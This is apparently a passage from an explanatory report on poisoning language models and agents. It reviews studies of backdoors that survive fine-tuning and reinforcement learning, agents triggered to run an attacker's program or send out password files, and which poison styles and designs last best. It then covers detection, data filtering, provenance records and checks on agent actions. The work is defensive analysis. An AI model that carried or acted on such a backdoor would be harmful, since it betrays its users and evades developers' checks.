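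The figure of 250 applies to a very simple behaviour, since any nonsense counts as success. The researchers also measured it straight after pre-training, before the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. A backdoor has to survive that training to work in a finished product.

### Pre-training poison after safety training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test from start to finish whether further training removes poison. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of helpful and safe answers, and trained them to prefer better answers to worse ones.

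Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after further training. One made the model write gibberish, in some cases every time the trigger appeared, and it persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poison. Another made the model repeat private text from its prompt. The third needed no trigger and made the model favour a chosen product or false claim for every user.

The fourth attack, meant to make the model obey harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably survive further training. One plausible reason is that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which opposes this behaviour, but does not address gibberish after an unknown phrase. Another, suggested by Zhang and colleagues, is that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour in the first place.

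Earlier work at Anthropic had a more worrying result. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts that a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors the researchers had planted. They inserted the backdoors after pre-training by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, which may have made the backdoors stronger than any an outsider could plant through web pages. The models were also larger than those in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

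Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the same question on AI agents that run commands on a user's computer. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison. All later training used clean data and consisted of fine-tuning, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program.

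The table shows how often the finished agent did this at least once in 32 attempts at the same request:

| Parameters | Trigger is ordinary text in the user's request | Trigger is a rare string in other material |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The clean stages after fine-tuning had no noticeable effect. Before fine-tuning the rate was low, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. A developer who tested the model then could have missed a backdoor that clean fine-tuning would make usable.

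Counting a success in any of 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would succeed only about 8% of the time. The true average may be higher, since some requests are more likely than others to set off the backdoor, but the table doesn't show that the agent obeys the attacker in nine of ten attempts. Still, an attacker whose trigger appears often on many computers may need only one success.

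In this experiment, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 short documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each. This suggests that teaching a model a complex behaviour that must survive several stages of training takes far more poison than the 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. However, the result comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not try so little poison with the more effective trigger.

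The attack's success depended heavily on the style of the poisoned documents. At the same 0.1%, the final success rate for the largest model was 92.7% with one style and 3.2% with another, so a developer can't judge the danger from the quantity of poison alone.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could check their own training by planting a few harmless backdoors in the pre-training data and seeing whether any survive in the finished model. A surviving backdoor would show that the later training does not reliably remove poison, but even if none survived, a real attacker's backdoor could still have done so, because backdoors vary widely in how well they last.

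### Backdoors in models that developers download

Many developers build on a model that someone else trained. An attacker who had complete control over that training could give the model a much stronger backdoor than an outsider could by altering web pages.

In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft analysis from November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that with coding agents, poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine. A developer can therefore inherit poison from the starting model or add more through the data used to adapt it.

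Zhan and colleagues measured how much of an inherited backdoor survives. They planted one in three coding models that made the agent send a file of passwords and access keys to an attacker. A developer then fine-tuned each model on clean programming tasks and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The researchers also prepared a second version of each model with a backdoor designed to last. The table gives attack success rates over 100 test cases:

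| Parameters | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor after reinforcement learning | Lasting backdoor after fine-tuning | Lasting backdoor after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect of the ordinary backdoors, which had worked every time before the developer's training. Reinforcement learning changed almost nothing, and differences of one or two test cases are too small to interpret. Zhan and colleagues point to a similar result in *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), where reinforcement learning improved agents' performance on normal tasks but left attack success essentially unchanged.

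The largest model solved 101 of 300 programming problems before the researchers planted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards. A developer who compared it with the original would have noticed that something was wrong, though not necessarily what it was. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models, by contrast, did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

Training for longer helped much only with new data. Another 3,100 updates on the same examples reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 17%. When the researchers then trained a version at 17% on examples it had not seen, the rate fell to 2%. But the new examples came from failed attempts at programming tasks, and the researchers did not check whether the model remained useful.

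A remaining success rate of 2% is still dangerous if the trigger appears often. Over 50 independent cases with the trigger, the attack would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A low rate also makes the backdoor harder to find. A tester who included the trigger in ten tasks would certainly have seen the original backdoor work, but would have an 82% chance of missing the weakened one.

Other experiments give very different survival rates. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted backdoors that made small models refuse to answer. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the original task, which was to judge whether a review is positive, and after that on programming and mathematics. The table shows attack success on two of the models:

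| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-1.5B at release | Qwen2.5-1.5B after both rounds | LLaMA3.2-1B at release | LLaMA3.2-1B after both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 46% | 0% | 87% | 2% |
| BadNet-CE | 100% | 17% | 100% | 29% |
| BadEdit | 53% | 52% | 49% | 55% |
| P-Trojan, designed to last | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cui and colleagues summarise the earlier methods as losing 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds. Individual results range from almost total loss to no loss, so the summary is a poor guide to any one backdoor. A low rate can also rise again. In the Qwen model, BadNet-CE's rate fell to 4% after the round on reviews, then rose to 17% after the round on programming and mathematics.

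Cui and colleagues found that the P-Trojan backdoor survived further training almost perfectly, but they used small models and a simple task, and the result may not carry over to other settings. When Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to a coding agent, 52% of attacks succeeded after fine-tuning, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor in the same test.

Training a model on new tasks tends to make it worse at old ones, so developers often mix in some old examples. In the P-Trojan experiments, the Qwen model's accuracy on reviews fell to 81% without old examples, and the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%. With clean old examples, accuracy was 88% and the backdoor worked every time. Keeping old training data protected self-trained malware detectors from their own mistakes, but here it preserved the backdoor as well as the skill the developer wanted to keep.

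### Training against a known behaviour

Fine-tuning is much more effective if the developer knows the hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues tested this on models that switched from English to German after a trigger. They fine-tuned the models on German questions answered in English, which trains against the behaviour without using the trigger. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero.

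Training a model against a specific poisoned behaviour takes very little compute compared with pre-training, but the developer has to guess which behaviour the attacker planted. A poisoned agent might leak passwords, delete files or add a flaw to a program, and training against one of these may do nothing about the others.

Ordinary clean data can also work if there is enough of it. In another of Souly and colleagues' tests, a poisoned Llama model obeyed harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Fine-tuning the model on 100,000 harmless examples reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. This backdoor came from poisoned fine-tuning data, so the result doesn't show that the same amount of clean data would remove one planted during pre-training.

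Another approach, machine unlearning, tries to make the model behave as though it had never seen the poisoned examples, without retraining it from scratch. The developer has to find those examples first, so unlearning can't target poison that hasn't been discovered.

Finding some of the poisoned examples may not be enough to remove a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' ordinary trigger was a family of similar texts. After fine-tuning, the backdoor worked about as well on members of the family that had never appeared in the poison (92.0%) as on those that had (92.2%). A method that only suppressed the model's response to the known examples could leave the backdoor working on the other texts in the family.

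### Searching for the trigger

A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know what it does can look for the trigger. Souly and colleagues describe tools that search the inputs for odd strings, try to reconstruct a trigger from the model itself, or compare the model's internal patterns with those of clean models. A tool can also alter each input slightly, which may break the trigger, but this fails if the trigger is the meaning of a passage rather than its exact wording.

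As Microsoft notes, a poisoned model is hard to detect because it behaves normally under almost all conditions. A search for odd strings can find rare triggers, but it would also flag the many harmless oddities in real text. It would miss triggers made of ordinary text that users write for legitimate reasons, like those of Hu and colleagues.

Cui and colleagues tested BadActs, a detector that examines a model's internal activity as the model processes each input. It caught 99% of the inputs with P-Trojan's trigger but also flagged 10% of harmless ones. That false-positive rate is far too high for blocking requests, but the detector could help an investigator choose which inputs to examine.

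### Training again on screened data

Training from scratch is the only one of these remedies that discards the poisoned weights, but it takes the most computation. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' study was trained on 260 billion tokens, while their smallest repair used a hundred examples. Retraining also works only if the developer first removes enough of the poison from the data.

Suppose an attacker has planted N documents and the developer wants no more than 100 to remain, the number that failed in Souly and colleagues' gibberish test. The filter has to catch at least this share:

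share to catch = 1 − 100 ÷ N

To leave at most 100 poisoned documents, the filter has to catch 60% of 250, 96% of 2,500, or 99.6% of 25,000. An attacker who can easily publish more documents can overcome a good filter. The limit of 100 is only an illustration, because a different attack might need fewer documents.

Zhang and colleagues expect filters to catch some kinds of poison better than others. A filter for unpredictable text may well remove gibberish, and one for offensive text may remove some harmful conversations. Documents that make a false claim in ordinary English would probably pass both. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison also read like ordinary prose and had no unusual format for a filter to detect.

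The developer does have some advantages. A filter for training data can be much stricter than a spam filter, because it can wrongly discard many harmless documents without anybody losing an important message. But crude rules can remove most of what some minority groups have written about their own lives. The developer also responds last, as Souly and colleagues point out, and can inspect both the data and the trained model for poison.

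### Records of data and weights

To use that advantage, a developer has to know what data each model was trained on. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that poisoned examples can leave no obvious trace in the finished model. If researchers later discover that a public dataset is poisoned, a developer without records can't tell which of its models were trained on it.

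Useful records list the source of each part of the data, a hash of every file, and the model each new version started from. With these records, the developer can trace a poisoned dataset to the models trained on it and all later versions built from them, and find a clean checkpoint to restore if one exists.

Records show where something came from but not whether it is safe. A trusted publisher may have collected poisoned web pages without knowing it, and attackers can take over a publisher's account. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers did so in June 2026 and released malicious software packages that carried the usual signatures of integrity. Attackers could release malicious model weights in the same way.

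Tracing the poison also doesn't repair copies outside the developer's control. An outdated copy on someone's computer keeps its backdoor at full strength until the owner replaces it. Models that other companies have fine-tuned from the poisoned model may have a weaker backdoor that those companies' tests can't find, so the developer has to warn the companies as well as its own users.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect, since clean data can't be guaranteed. Their backdoor had to run a command to do any harm, whatever triggered it, so the same limits on an agent's powers that protect against prompt injection would also help against undiscovered poison. This protection works whether or not the model has been updated, but it does little against a backdoor that does harm through the text the model writes, such as a preference for one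 company's products or a subtle flaw in a program the user asked for.
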